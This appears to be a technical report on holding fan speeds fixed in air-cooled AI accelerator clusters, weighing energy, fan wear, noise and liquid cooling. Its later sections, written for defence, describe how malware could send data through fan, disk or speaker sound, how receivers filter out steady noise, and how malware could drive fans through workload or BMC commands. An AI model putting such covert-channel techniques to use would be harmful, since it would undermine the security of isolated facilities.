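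Suppliers and reviewers give similar figures. In a cost example, Supermicro (2023) puts a server with eight H100 GPUs at 7,000 watts with air cooling and 6,300 with liquid cooling, a difference of 10%. ServeTheHome's *Estimating the Power Consumption Impact of Liquid Cooling* gives a rule of thumb that fans use 10 to 20% of a modern server's power.

NVIDIA does not list fan power separately for the DGX B300. A reasonable working assumption is that the fans use 10% of the system's 14.5 kilowatts, or 1.45 kilowatts, at a 70% duty cycle. At a 6% share, they would use 0.87 kilowatts, and at 16%, 2.3 kilowatts.

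### The mean of the cubes

Suppose a server's fans spend half their time at 50% of full speed and half at 90%. Their average speed is 70%. Fixing them at 90% raises the average speed by 29%, but it raises their energy use by much more, because power follows the cube of speed:

| Fan setting | Average speed | Average power (full speed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time at 50%, half at 90% | 70% | (0.5³ + 0.9³) ÷ 2 = 0.427 |
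| Fixed at 90% | 90% | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Fixed at 70% | 70% | 0.7³ = 0.343 |

The fans use 0.729 ÷ 0.427 = 1.7 times as much energy when fixed at 90%. An operator has to cube each speed before averaging, because cubing the average speed gives 0.343, which would overstate the ratio as 2.1.

The last row shows that a constant speed does not in itself waste energy. At the same average speed, steady fans use 20% less energy than fans that alternate between slow and fast. ENERGY STAR, the US energy-efficiency programme, gives a similar example for data-centre air-conditioning units, where two units at half speed use a quarter of the fan energy of one at full speed. A fixed server fan uses more energy only because its speed has to suit the worst case, which is 90% in this example.

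Real fans follow the cube rule imperfectly. *Integrated Thermal and Power Management for Wave-Powered Subsea Data Centers* (2026) uses a formula that Garraghan and colleagues fitted to measurements of a Delta fan, where *n* is the speed in rpm:

power in watts = 2.46 × 10⁻⁴ *n* − 3.70 × 10⁻⁸ *n*² + 3.11 × 10⁻¹² *n*³

At 7,000 rpm this gives 0.98 watts, and at 12,600 rpm, 1.8 times as fast, it gives 3.45 watts. Power rises by a factor of 3.5, where the cube rule predicts 5.8. If a fan spends equal time at each speed, fixing it at the higher one multiplies its energy use by 1.56, compared with 1.7 under the cube rule.

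### Busy and idle clusters

The extra energy depends mostly on how much of the time the fans would have run fast anyway. If the fans in the example ran at 90% speed for nine-tenths of the time, fixing them at that speed would use only 9% more fan energy. If they ran at 90% for a fifth of the time, fixing them there would triple their energy use.

A large training run is close to the first case. Kurzynski and colleagues note that training uses nearly all the power set aside for it, while inference (running a finished model to answer requests) leaves much more unused.

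Some automatic curves run the fans very fast under load. *Working with GPUs* gives an example of a newer H100 server curve, which sets the fans to 20% when a GPU is at 45 °C, 70% at 70 °C and 100% at 80 °C. If a training job kept the GPUs at 80 °C under that curve, fixing the fans at 83% would save fan energy, though the GPUs would run hotter.

Servers for development or inference may sit idle for hours. ServeTheHome's review *Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNHR 8x NVIDIA H200 GPU Air Cooled AI Server* reports that this eight-GPU server draws just over 2 kilowatts at idle and around 10 at peak. With fan speeds fixed, fans that could have slowed almost to a stop account for a large part of the idle power. In the comparison by Latif and colleagues, the air-cooled server drew only 0.39 kilowatts more than the liquid-cooled one at idle. If that gap is mostly fan power, holding the fans at their busy speed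 would add about 0.6 kilowatts to an idle server that draws 2.17.

### From one server to 10,000 accelerators

With the DGX B300's fans fixed at 83%, the cube rule gives a fan power of 1.45 × (83 ÷ 70)³ = 2.42 kilowatts. A training server whose fans would otherwise run at 70% therefore uses an extra 0.97 kilowatts, or 6.7% of its maximum power.

Suppose a server is busy half the time, and automatic control would run its fans at 70% during work and 30% at idle. The fans would average 0.78 kilowatts, so fixing them at 83% adds 1.64 kilowatts. If the server idles at a fifth of its peak power, as the H200 server does, it draws about 8.7 kilowatts on average, and the fixed speed adds 19% to that.

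Scaling up to 10,000 accelerators, or 1,250 eight-GPU servers, requires three more assumptions. Each rack holds four servers, as the model code of Supermicro's air-cooled B200 cluster suggests. Electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, and the cluster runs all year.

| Cluster and fixed speed | Extra per server | Extra per rack | Extra for 10,000 accelerators | Extra energy per year | Cost per year |
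|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 83% | 0.97 kW | 3.9 kW | 1.2 MW | 10,600 MWh | $0.85 million |
| Half idle, 83% | 1.64 kW | 6.5 kW | 2.0 MW | 17,900 MWh | $1.4 million |
| Training, 100% | 2.78 kW | 11 kW | 3.5 MW | 30,400 MWh | $2.4 million |
| Half idle, 100% | 3.45 kW | 14 kW | 4.3 MW | 37,700 MWh | $3.0 million |

The largest uncertainty is the share of server power that fans use. If that share is 6% instead of the assumed 10%, the first row falls to 0.7 megawatts and about $0.5 million a year. At 16%, the row rises to 1.9 megawatts and $1.4 million.

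The extra energy also depends on air temperature. The 70% baseline is for air at 30 °C, and many halls are cooler. With air at 22 °C, automatic control could keep the chips within the same limit at about 61% fan speed, so the fixed speed would add 1.4 kilowatts per training server, or 10% of the server's maximum power. The cluster would then use an extra 1.8 megawatts, costing about $1.3 million a year.

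Removing the extra heat also takes energy. At a site whose cooling and electrical losses add 10% to the computing load, the figures in the table rise by about a tenth.

Racks can be denser than this. Dell sells one with eight H100 servers that uses up to 70 kilowatts, and a 6.7% increase would add 4.7 kilowatts. Dell also advertises its automatic fan control as a way to reduce operating costs, and a fixed speed gives up that saving.

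All these sums are small compared with the price of the hardware. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) put the price of an H100 at around $40,000 in its year of release, so 10,000 accelerators would cost $400 million. Five years of extra electricity for a training cluster at 83% costs about 1% of that.

### Accelerators displaced by fans

Many AI data centres cannot buy more power at any price in the short term, so power used by fans is unavailable to GPUs. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe power supply as a tighter limit than the supply of accelerators. They treat the electricity bill as secondary, because buildings and accelerators cost far more.

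A site limited to 18.1 megawatts for computing can run 1,250 servers at 14.5 kilowatts each. Fixing the fans at 83% raises each server's power use to 15.5 kilowatts, so the site can run only 1,171. The operator doesn't have to buy the other 79 servers, which would hold about 630 accelerators, but the cluster has 6% less computing capacity.

Meta's planning figures allow a similar estimate for a larger site. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that a 150-megawatt data centre could hold 108,000 H100 GPUs, allowing 17.7 kilowatts for each rack of 16. If fixed fans raised each rack's power by 6.7%, the site could hold only about 101,000.

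Lowering the GPUs' power limit may reduce performance less than removing servers. In Meta's projections for the GB200, a liquid-cooled accelerator, cutting the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces performance by 5%. The extra fan power on the DGX B300 is about 120 watts per GPU. If its GPUs respond similarly, the operator could lower each one's limit by that amount, keep all 10,000, and lose about 3% of their performance. The GPUs would also produce less heat, so the operator could lower the fixed fan speed slightly. The lower power limit helps only if malware cannot raise it again.

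Some operators would lose no capacity, because cautious planners already reserve enough power for automatically controlled fans to run at full speed on a hot day or after a fault. Operators would lose capacity where planners count on the fans running slower most of the time. Meta's method, for example, reduces a rack's estimated peak by about 10% because the rack's components rarely all peak together. Fixed-speed fans draw the same power all the time, so a planner cannot apply that reduction to them.

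### Cooler chips and warmer air

Faster fans save some energy in the GPUs by keeping them cooler. Transistors leak a small current even when they are not switching, and the leakage grows with temperature, so cooler GPUs need less power for the same work.

The comparison of air and liquid cooling gives an idea of the size of the effect. In the language-model tests, the liquid-cooled GPUs drew 4.1 to 4.5% less power than the air-cooled ones. In a separate stress test, they ran at 41 to 50 °C, compared with 54 to 72 °C for the air-cooled GPUs. The midpoints of those ranges give a power saving of about 0.25% per degree.

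A GPU that is 45 °C warmer than the incoming air at a 70% duty cycle would be about 38 °C warmer at 83%. For eight GPUs at 1,100 watts each, running 7 °C cooler saves about 0.15 kilowatts, which offsets roughly a sixth of the extra 0.97 kilowatts of fan power.

Older measurements also show that the benefit of faster fans is limited. *The L-CSC cluster* (2018) describes a supercomputer that topped an energy-efficiency ranking in 2014. Its operators found that total power under heavy load was lowest at a fan speed of 40%. Slower fans let the GPUs heat up, while above 40% the total power rose more steeply. The operators also slowed the fans as the load fell towards the end of a run, which a fixed speed rules out.

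By the same rough figures, the total of fan and leakage power for the DGX B300 is lowest at a duty cycle of about 48%. At that speed, a GPU in 30 °C air would reach about 96 °C, well above its limit. At any safe speed, therefore, running the fans faster adds more fan power than it saves in leakage.

If a GPU reaches its power limit, more cooling may make it faster instead of reducing its power use. The liquid-cooled GPUs did 17% more computing in the stress test. The average gain in ordinary training and fine-tuning was only 0.3%, so an operator shouldn't count on faster fans to speed up a job.

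Warmer supply air could save more. *HeatCache* (2026) cites a guideline that raising a data centre's operating temperature by one degree saves about 2 to 5% of cooling energy. A fixed fan speed chosen for 30 °C air lets the hall run at 30 °C all year. If the hall was at 22 °C before, the guideline implies a saving of 16 to 40% of cooling energy.

How much power this saves depends on the cooling plant. If the plant uses 20% as much power as the 18.1-megawatt cluster, the saving is 0.6 to 1.5 megawatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts of extra fan power. If it uses only 5%, the saving is 0.15 to 0.36 megawatts. In either case, leakage in the warmer chips would use about 0.2 megawatts more.

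An operator whose fans are automatic can also run a warmer hall, but the fans would speed up from about 61% to 70% and use 0.6 megawatts more. Fixed fans use the same power in warm air as in cool air, so an operator who has them gains more from a warmer hall. The drawback is that the warmer air leaves a smaller margin before the emergency override starts.

### Why PUE hides the cost

Data centres commonly report their efficiency as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

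PUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 10% to the computing load. The fans inside a server draw power from the server's own supply, so a meter at the plug includes their energy in the computing load. Newkirk and colleagues point out that this applies to the 12 fan modules in NVIDIA's H100 server.

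Suppose the 18.1-megawatt cluster has a PUE of 1.10, with 1.8 megawatts of overhead. Fixing the fans at 83% adds 1.2 megawatts to the computing load. If the overhead stays the same, the PUE falls to 1.09, and the site appears more efficient although it uses more energy for the same computing. If the cooling plant's power rises in proportion to the heat, the PUE stays at 1.10, so an operator could not detect the extra fan power from the PUE in either case.

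PUE can also make warmer air look better than it is. With automatic fans, raising the hall temperature reduces the cooling plant's power but increases the servers' fan power. The PUE improves even if the fans' extra power exceeds the cooling plant's savings.

The operator could learn more by running the same job twice on the same servers, once with automatic fans and once at the fixed speed, and comparing the energy used at the plug. This would account for the energy saved through lower leakage and any change in the job's running time. Repeating the test at idle would show the extra energy used by servers that are often unused.

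### Is full speed a huge waste?

Islam and colleagues rejected constant maximum fan speed because it would waste energy, and the estimates for an air-cooled accelerator server largely support this objection. At 100% speed, the fans of the DGX B300 would draw about 4.2 kilowatts, and a busy training server would use 19% more power. A site with a fixed power limit could therefore run about 16% fewer accelerators. In the half-idle cluster, running the fans at full speed would raise average energy use by about 40%.

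The 4.2-kilowatt figure may be too high. Fifteen of Sanyo Denki's 80 mm fans, at 110.4 watts each, would draw only 1.7 kilowatts at full speed. The rear fans in Lenovo's B300 server are the same size, but their peak speed is a third higher, so by the cube rule fifteen of them would draw 3.9 kilowatts. If the total were 1.7 kilowatts, going from 70% to full speed would add 1.1 kilowatts, or about 8% of the server's power.

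By the cube rule, fans fixed at 83% of their maximum speed use 43% less power than at full speed, but operators whose servers offer no such setting would have to run them at full speed.

The waste also matters less in a small cluster. An isolated cluster of 64 accelerators, running steadily, would spend about $5,400 a year on the extra electricity with its fans at 83% speed and $15,600 with them at full speed. An operator with that few servers might reasonably choose full speed to avoid modifying the firmware.

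## Bearing wear and noise

Fans fixed at 83% speed wear out somewhat sooner and are somewhat louder than fans running at 70%. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need roughly 30 to 45 more replacement fans a year. Each server would be about 4 dB louder, enough to push an already noisy hall past the level at which staff need hearing protection.

### How fans fail

Most fans fail at the bearings, which hold the spinning shaft. The grease in a ball bearing slowly evaporates and oxidises, and heat speeds this up. As the grease breaks down, friction rises and the fan gets slower and noisier. According to Electronics Cooling's *How to evaluate fan life* (1996), the fan's electronics matter less, although they can cause early failures in direct-current fans, such as those in servers.

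The metal in a bearing also suffers fatigue as the balls roll over it. The standard method, ISO 281, counts this life in revolutions:

fatigue life = (load rating ÷ load)³ × 1 million revolutions

The magazine gives the example of a fan turning at 2,200 rpm, with a bearing load of 0.96 kg and a load rating of 57 kg. By this formula, fatigue would take about 209 billion revolutions, or 1.6 million hours, but the grease would last only about 102,000 hours. Fatigue life in hours is inversely proportional to speed, but even at 16,000 rpm the same bearing under the same load would last about 25 years. ebm-papst's *The formula for the mechanical service life of fans* also treats grease as the usual limit, because the forces in a fan are fairly low.

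Makers state a fan's expected life as its L10 life, the running time by which 10% of fans have failed. Sanyo Denki's *Understanding Fan Life* gives a standard figure of 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, at 60 °C. The company runs ten samples continuously at a 100% duty cycle and counts a fan as failed when it slows to 70% of its rated speed.

These ratings are extrapolated. According to a calculation in Electronics Cooling, proving an L10 life of 80,000 hours with 90% confidence would mean running 30 fans for nearly eight years each without a failure. Makers therefore test fans in hotter air and scale up the result. The five makers in the magazine's comparison assumed that fans last 1.3 to 2 times as long for every 10 °C drop in temperature. *Method for estimating fan life*, a patent by Wang and Cheng (2012), uses a factor of 1.5. The five makers also disagreed about what counts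 as a failure. Two counted a 10% loss of speed, while another ignored any loss of speed short of a complete stop.

A 30% loss of speed is far more than a fixed-speed server can tolerate. At a fixed duty cycle, a worn fan could use up the cooling margin while still meeting the maker's definition of a working fan. If the BMC holds a fixed rpm, it raises the duty cycle to compensate for wear. A fan held at 83% of its original top speed reaches a 100% duty cycle once wear has cut its top speed by 17%, and further wear slows it down.

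The operator should therefore set an alarm for a much smaller change, such as a 5% drop in speed or rise in duty cycle. In their Oracle patent, *Estimating the remaining useful life for cooling fans*, Gross, Bougaev and colleagues (2022) warn that an ageing fan held at constant speed draws more and more current, which can trip a circuit breaker. The rising current is also an early sign of wear, and is easier to spot when the fan speed never changes.

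### How speed shortens fan life

Electronics Cooling gives a formula for grease life based on tests of electric-motor bearings:

log₁₀(L10 in hours) = −2.6 + 2,450 ÷ *T* − 0.301 *S*

*T* is the bearing temperature in kelvin. For a given bearing and load, with ordinary grease, *S* is proportional to speed, and each increase of 1 in *S* halves the fan's life. Advanced Energy's *A model for reliability* describes using the same equation for the fans in the company's power supplies.

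For the slow fan in the magazine's example, *S* is 0.56, so running 19% faster shortens its life by only 7%. Speed matters more for server fans. If a fan with the 19,500 rpm peak of Lenovo's rear fans used the same bearing under the same load, going from 70% to 83% of peak speed would raise *S* from 3.5 to 4.1 and shorten its life by 36%.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. Electronics Cooling recommends the formula for comparing designs rather than predicting a fan's life, and notes that it can underestimate how long modern greases last. Oriental Motor's *Service Life* uses a similar formula, but the company designs its fans so that speed has very little effect on bearing life. ebm-papst, by contrast, reports that its fans last longer when they run slower than planned.

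Faster fans also run slightly cooler if they sit behind the GPUs. In the DGX B300, air that enters at 30 °C reaches the back at about 47.5 °C with the fans at 70% and 44.8 °C with them at 83%. Sanyo Denki rates one of its fans at 40,000 hours at 60 °C and 70,000 hours at 40 °C. By those figures, the cooler air extends the fans' life by about 8%. According to DigiKey, the benefit of further cooling usually levels off at about 40 °C.

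### Replacements in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators

Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780* lists 20 fans for this eight-GPU server, so 1,250 servers would have 25,000 fans. The following estimate assumes that the fans run continuously for five years at the air temperatures calculated for the DGX B300, and that they have the same life ratings as Sanyo Denki's fan. Those ratings apply at full speed, so fans that run slower should last longer.

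How much longer is uncertain, so the table shows two cases. In one, fan life is inversely proportional to speed. In the other, it follows the grease formula, applied to the bearing in the magazine's example.

| Fan speed | L10 life, inverse to speed | Replacements a year | L10 life, grease formula | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81,000 hours | 151 | 160,000 hours | 40 |
| 83% | 74,000 hours | 182 | 110,000 hours | 83 |
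| 100% | 66,000 hours | 229 | 66,000 hours | 229 |

Fixing the fans at 83% adds 31 replacements a year in the inverse-speed case and 43 by the grease formula. Running them at full speed adds 78 and 189, respectively.

The yearly figures come from the Weibull distribution, which Electronics Cooling recommends because it reflects the way fans wear out with age:

share of fans failed by time *t* = 1 − e^(−0.105 (*t* ÷ L10)^β)

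The exponent β sets how strongly failures increase with age. With β = 2, which the magazine uses in one of its examples, about 4% of the failures over five years happen in the first year and over a third in the fifth. The yearly number should keep rising if the operator keeps the cluster longer.

Gross and colleagues put the price of a server fan at about $20. Even at ten times that price, 43 extra fans would cost $8,600 a year, about 1% of the $0.85 million that the faster fans add to the electricity bill.

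Gross and colleagues also describe a way to predict when each fan will fail. Their system records how long the fan runs in each speed range and combines this with measured times to failure for that range. A fan at a fixed speed stays in one range, so the operator needs test data for only that speed.

### Field data

Fans account for a small and varying share of hardware failures. In *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?*, Wang, Zhang and Xu examined more than 290,000 failure tickets from 2012 to 2016, and fans made up 0.19% of them. In *Disk failures in the real world*, Schroeder and Gibson analysed older records from two internet service sites, where fans made up 8.0% and 2.2% of hardware replacements.

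The most relevant data come from a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 2 of the job's 678 unexpected interruptions to system cooling. The number of fan failures was probably higher, because a server with a spare fan keeps running when one fails. None of these sources compares fixed with automatic fan speeds, so the extra wear remains an estimate.

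A single fan failure can lead to others. In *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, El-Sayed and Schroeder analysed nine years of records from clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hardware failures were about 40 times as likely on the day after a fan failure as on an average day, and another fan failure was about 120 times as likely within a month. El-Sayed and Schroeder found no significant effect from average temperature, so they blame brief periods of extreme heat. A fixed speed high enough to compensate for one failed fan should prevent that heat after the first failure, but not after a second in the same bank.

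Staff therefore need to replace failed fans promptly. Wang and colleagues found that fans were among the parts with the slowest median response times, at 7 to 18 days. With 182 failures a year and a wait of 18 days, about one server a year would lose a second fan before anyone replaced the first. This estimate assumes that fans fail independently, but the Los Alamos records suggest they do not.

### Technicians in a secure hall

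Each fan replacement brings a technician into the hall, perhaps with a phone that could act as a receiver or a removable drive that carries malware. The extra visits are few compared with those for other repairs. Meta's training job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them related to hardware. At that rate, 1,250 servers would have about 820 hardware interruptions a year. If each needed one visit, the 31 to 43 extra visits for fans would add 4 to 5%.

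The operator can reduce the number of visits by replacing several worn fans at once. A technician can change the fifteen hot-swap GPU fans in Dell's server while it runs, but must shut it down to change the five cold-swap processor fans.

### Starts, stops and resonance

Running a fan constantly avoids some stress on the bearings, because each start accelerates them from rest to full speed. Electronics Cooling describes one start every eight hours as typical for a personal computer. Wang and Cheng's test includes more than ten cycles of 120 seconds on and 10 seconds off after every 200 to 350 hours of continuous running.

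The benefit is probably small in a training cluster because the fans seldom stop, and under automatic control they mostly move between medium and high speeds. No source gives measurements of the wear these smaller speed changes cause.

Running fans continuously can also hide a fault. Oriental Motor explains that old grease increases the torque needed to start a fan and may prevent it from starting. A worn fan could therefore run for years at a fixed speed and then fail to restart after a power cut or planned shutdown. An operator should keep spare fans in stock, or restart a few servers at a time to find weak fans.

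Resonance can make a fixed speed better or worse than a varying one. Every chassis has natural frequencies at which it vibrates strongly. A fan under automatic control may pass through one of them many times a day. A fixed speed can avoid them all, but a badly chosen one could keep the chassis vibrating at a natural frequency for years. The operator can measure vibration at several speeds near the intended one before choosing.

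### From one server to a hall

By the 50·log₁₀ rule, the increase in noise depends on how fast the fans would otherwise have run:

| Speed under automatic control | Increase at a fixed 83% | Increase at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (busy, air at 30 °C) | 3.7 dB | 7.7 dB |
| 61% (busy, air at 22 °C) | 6.7 dB | 10.7 dB |
| 30% (idle) | 22 dB | 26 dB |

According to Sultan, Katiyar and Sarangi in *Noise Aware Scheduling in Data Centers*, people can just notice a change of 3 dB and hear a 10 dB increase as a doubling of loudness. A busy server therefore sounds only slightly louder with its fans at 83% than at 70%, but an idle server at 83% sounds more than four times as loud as it does at its usual idle fan speed.

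Dell's declared noise figures for a smaller server with 300-watt GPUs cover a similar range. The server emits 64 dB of sound power while operating in 25 °C air and 90 dB at maximum load in 35 °C air. The sound pressure level, which is closer to what a person nearby hears, rises from 48 to 76 dB.

To combine several independent sources, engineers add their sound powers, not their decibels. For *n* equally loud servers, the result is:

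combined level = level of one server + 10·log₁₀(*n*)

Four servers in a rack are 6 dB louder than one. All 1,250 servers together emit 31 dB more sound power than one, though a person in the hall mostly hears the nearest racks. If every server gets 3.7 dB louder, their combined noise rises by 3.7 dB, however many there are.

The air conditioning also contributes to the noise. Suppose a hall is at 80 dB, with servers and cooling units each producing half the sound power. Making only the servers 3.7 dB louder raises the total by 2.2 dB. But fans at 83% move 19% more air than at 70%, and the cooling units may have to speed up by the same proportion to supply it. The total would then rise by the full 3.7 dB.

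Upsite's *Airflow Management Considerations for a New Data Center* (2017) reports noise levels at 14 points in a working data hall. They ranged from 70.9 to 80.3 dBA (decibels weighted to match the ear's sensitivity) and averaged 75.5 dBA. Halls full of eight-GPU servers are probably louder. Upsite also cites a baseline of 84 dBA from ASHRAE, the engineering society that publishes temperature guidelines for data centres, and suggests that this figure may reflect denser halls than most at the time.

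ASHRAE's estimates show that warm air alone can make automatic fans just as loud. Compared with 25 °C, ASHRAE estimates that server noise is 4.7 dB higher at 30 °C, 6.4 dB higher at 35 °C and 8.4 dB higher at 40 °C. Fixing the fans at 83% instead of 70% therefore adds less noise than warming a hall with automatic fans from 25 to 30 °C. Upsite estimates a smaller increase for newer servers, 1.9 dB from 20 to 30 °C.

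Fixed speeds also rule out reducing noise by moving jobs between servers, which works only if fan speed follows the workload. In simulations, Sultan and colleagues used this method to cut the noise at chosen points in a data hall by 2 to 13 dB.

### Workplace limits

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) permits 8 hours a day at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 dB above that. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), whose limits are not binding, recommends at most 8 hours at 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3 dB above that.

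The table applies both rules to three halls, assuming that the whole noise level rises with the fans:

| Level with fans at 70% | New fan speed | New level | OSHA limit | NIOSH limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5 dBA (measured average) | 83% | 79.2 dBA | Full shift | Full shift |
| 75.5 dBA | 100% | 83.2 dBA | Full shift | Full shift |
| 80 dBA | 83% | 83.7 dBA | Full shift | Full shift |
| 80 dBA | 100% | 87.7 dBA | Full shift | 4.3 hours |
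| 84 dBA (ASHRAE baseline) | 83% | 87.7 dBA | Full shift | 4.3 hours |
| 84 dBA | 100% | 91.7 dBA | 6.3 hours | 1.7 hours |

US employers must run a hearing conservation programme, with hearing tests and free protectors, once a worker's noise exposure averages 85 dBA over an 8-hour day. Above 90 dBA, workers must wear protectors if the employer cannot reduce their exposure in other ways.

European Union Directive 2003/10/EC sets lower thresholds. Employers must offer hearing protection when a worker's daily average exceeds 80 dBA, and workers must wear it from 85 dBA. The daily average at the ear, allowing for any protection worn, may not exceed 87 dBA.

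Both systems average exposure over the day, so short visits count for less. Under the EU method, an hour at 87.7 dBA followed by seven quiet hours gives a daily average of 78.7 dBA, which is below the lowest threshold. An hour at 91.7 dBA gives an average of 82.7 dBA, so the employer would have to offer hearing protection.

Noise-cancelling headphones are a poor choice in an isolated hall. Sultan and colleagues note that such headphones work mainly on steady noise between 100 and 500 Hz, while noise in real data centres can extend to 3,000 Hz. The headphones also contain microphones and often a radio, so a compromised pair could act as a receiver. Foam earplugs and passive earmuffs avoid both problems.

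### Hard disks

HPE has warned that strong fan vibration can slow down hard disks. Gross and colleagues explain that a disk's write head has to follow a track only about 20 nanometres wide, so even slight vibration can disturb it. Worn fans vibrate more, which makes this problem worse and can speed up wear in neighbouring fans.

Solid-state drives have no moving heads, so this problem does not affect accelerator servers that use them, such as Meta's training servers. Salpekar and colleagues attribute an increasing number of failures in those servers' drives to a firmware bug and do not mention vibration.

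Storage servers in the same hall may still use hard disks. An operator who fixes the fan speeds on these servers should measure disk throughput at the chosen speed, and again as the fans age. If throughput drops, a slightly different speed may move the fans' vibration away from a frequency that disturbs the disks.

### Do loud fans hide other signals?

Loud fans make other acoustic signals harder to pick up, but do not block them. Malware on a server with fixed fans could still try to send data through hard disk or speaker sounds. In open air, sound weakens by 6 dB with each doubling of distance, so with 3.7 dB of extra noise the receiver has to be about a third closer. Echoes make the effect less predictable in a hall.

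The receiver can also compensate by listening for longer. Most fan noise is a hiss spread over a wide range of frequencies, while a single tone occupies a very narrow band. If the hiss covers 100 to 3,000 Hz evenly, a receiver that listens only to a 2 Hz band around the tone picks up 2/2,900 of the noise power, a reduction of about 32 dB.

Halving the width of that band halves the noise again but doubles the time needed for each bit. An attacker can therefore overcome 3.7 dB of extra noise by sending bits 2.3 times more slowly, and the 7.7 dB added by running fans at full speed by sending them six times more slowly.

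The fans' own tones are even easier to remove. At a constant speed, their frequencies stay the same, so a receiver can cut them out with narrow filters, much as Islam and colleagues filtered out low-pitched air-conditioner noise. An attacker can also record the steady background in advance and subtract its average level at each frequency. Noise that changes unpredictably, such as deliberately added masking noise, is harder to remove this way.

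Sultan and colleagues say server noise is hard to filter out because it is random and covers a wide range of frequencies. They are writing about hearing protection, which requires cancelling the whole sound as it arrives, whereas a covert channel receiver only has to recognise one or two tones.

Fan noise is probably least effective at masking the near-ultrasonic sound that malware can play through a speaker, because most of the noise is at much lower frequencies. An operator who fixes fan speeds therefore still has to keep speakers out of the hall.

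## Liquid cooling and other defences compared with fixed fans

Liquid cooling closes the fan channel only if it removes every fan within a receiver's range. NVIDIA's newest accelerator racks have no fans in their compute trays, but the previous generation has 144 fans per rack, and makers still sell air-cooled servers. Most other defences, such as phone bans and random fan speeds, make a signal harder to receive, whereas a constant speed stops the fans from producing one. Fixed fan speeds do not block much faster channels that use light, radio or power lines.

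### Which accelerator racks still have fans

In 2020 Guri listed water cooling as a way to prevent vibration signals, but judged it too costly and impractical on a large scale. That objection makes sense for an office full of PCs but is much weaker for a new AI cluster, because makers have adopted liquid cooling to handle the chips' heat. In NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the head of the cooling company Motivair calls liquid cooling "mandatory" above a certain power per chip.

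| System | Fans in the compute trays or server? | Share of heat removed by air |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled server with eight B300 GPUs | Yes | Almost all |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | Yes | 10 to 15% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | No | None in the compute trays |

Supermicro (2026) offers an air-cooled server with eight B300 GPUs, similar to NVIDIA's DGX B300. According to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, the eight-GPU system in NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, has no air-cooled version.

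The GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 GPUs, combine liquid and air cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*. Lenovo's May 2026 product guide puts the GB300 rack's cooling at about 90% liquid and 10% air. Another Lenovo page lists 118 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 18 kilowatts of air cooling, and gives the liquid share as 85%. Air therefore removes roughly 13.5 to 18 kilowatts of heat per rack, about as much as in one DGX B300, which has a ninth as many GPUs.

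Each of the rack's 18 compute trays has eight 40 mm fans, with two rotors each and a top speed of 34,000 rpm. If the faster rotor has five blades, like the intake side of Sanyo Denki's 40 mm fan, its main tone at full speed is about 2,830 Hz, far above the low-pitched noise of air conditioning. The rack is still loud despite its liquid cooling. Lenovo estimates around 92 dBA behind it.

NVIDIA scheduled the Vera Rubin NVL72 to ship in the second half of 2026 and describes its compute trays and the trays that link its GPUs as fanless. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims that there are no fans "anywhere in the system". Other makers are building fanless machines on the same chips. One example is Dell's PowerEdge XE8812, described in Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs*.

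### Fans around a fanless tray

Power shelves, which convert mains electricity for the whole rack, are the most likely place to find an overlooked fan. The GB300 rack has six or eight shelves with six power supplies each, and Lenovo's guide lists the rack's ancillary systems as air-cooled. At 97.5% efficiency, the supplies produce about 3.5 kilowatts of heat when the rack draws 135 kilowatts. That heat rises and falls with the GPUs' power use, so fans that respond to it also follow the workload.

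GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four power shelves and two management switches. NVIDIA's description of the rack covers the liquid-cooled busbars, the metal bars that distribute power, but not how the shelves are cooled. A buyer who wants a rack with no fans should ask the supplier whether the shelves or switches have them.

The racks next to the GPUs matter too. In NVIDIA's full 40-rack Vera Rubin installation, the 1,152 GPUs fill only 16 racks. The other 24 hold processors, storage, network switches and a second type of accelerator. All of these racks can be fully liquid-cooled, but Supermicro's *Vera Rubin* also lists air-cooled versions of the processor racks, and StorageReview's *Supermicro Expands Liquid Cooling for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes the SN6600 network switch, which comes with either kind of cooling.

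Some liquid-cooling equipment has large fans. Supermicro's options include a liquid-to-air "sidecar", a radiator cabinet that stands beside the rack and blows the rack's heat into the hall. The sidecar suits a building with no cooling water, but it brings back the fan channel. If its fans follow the coolant temperature, malware can change their speed by changing the GPUs' workload.

NVIDIA's reference design sends the heat to dry coolers, which are large radiators outside the building. They normally have fans, which somebody beyond the site's fence might be able to hear. One rack produces less than 1% of the heat of an 18-megawatt cluster, so malware would need to control many racks to change the fans' speed noticeably.

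### Fixed fans in a part-liquid rack

According to Lenovo, the firmware in a GB300 tray sets the fan speed using the temperatures of the incoming air and the air-cooled parts, including the network transceivers, solid-state drives and power distribution board. GPU temperature no longer sets the fan speed, but malware could still heat the drives by writing to them continuously, or the transceivers by sending a lot of traffic.

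The GPUs may also affect the fans by heating the power distribution board, which carries the tray's electricity. The heat from the board's electrical resistance grows with the square of the current, so it increases 25-fold if the tray's power rises from a fifth of its peak to the full amount. With a locked fan curve, the fans in a part-liquid rack therefore probably still follow the workload, but less closely than those in an air-cooled server.

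Malware might also command the fans directly. Lenovo lists IPMI and Redfish links between the tray's main processors and its BMC, and an operator would have to check that the BMC rejects fan commands over both.

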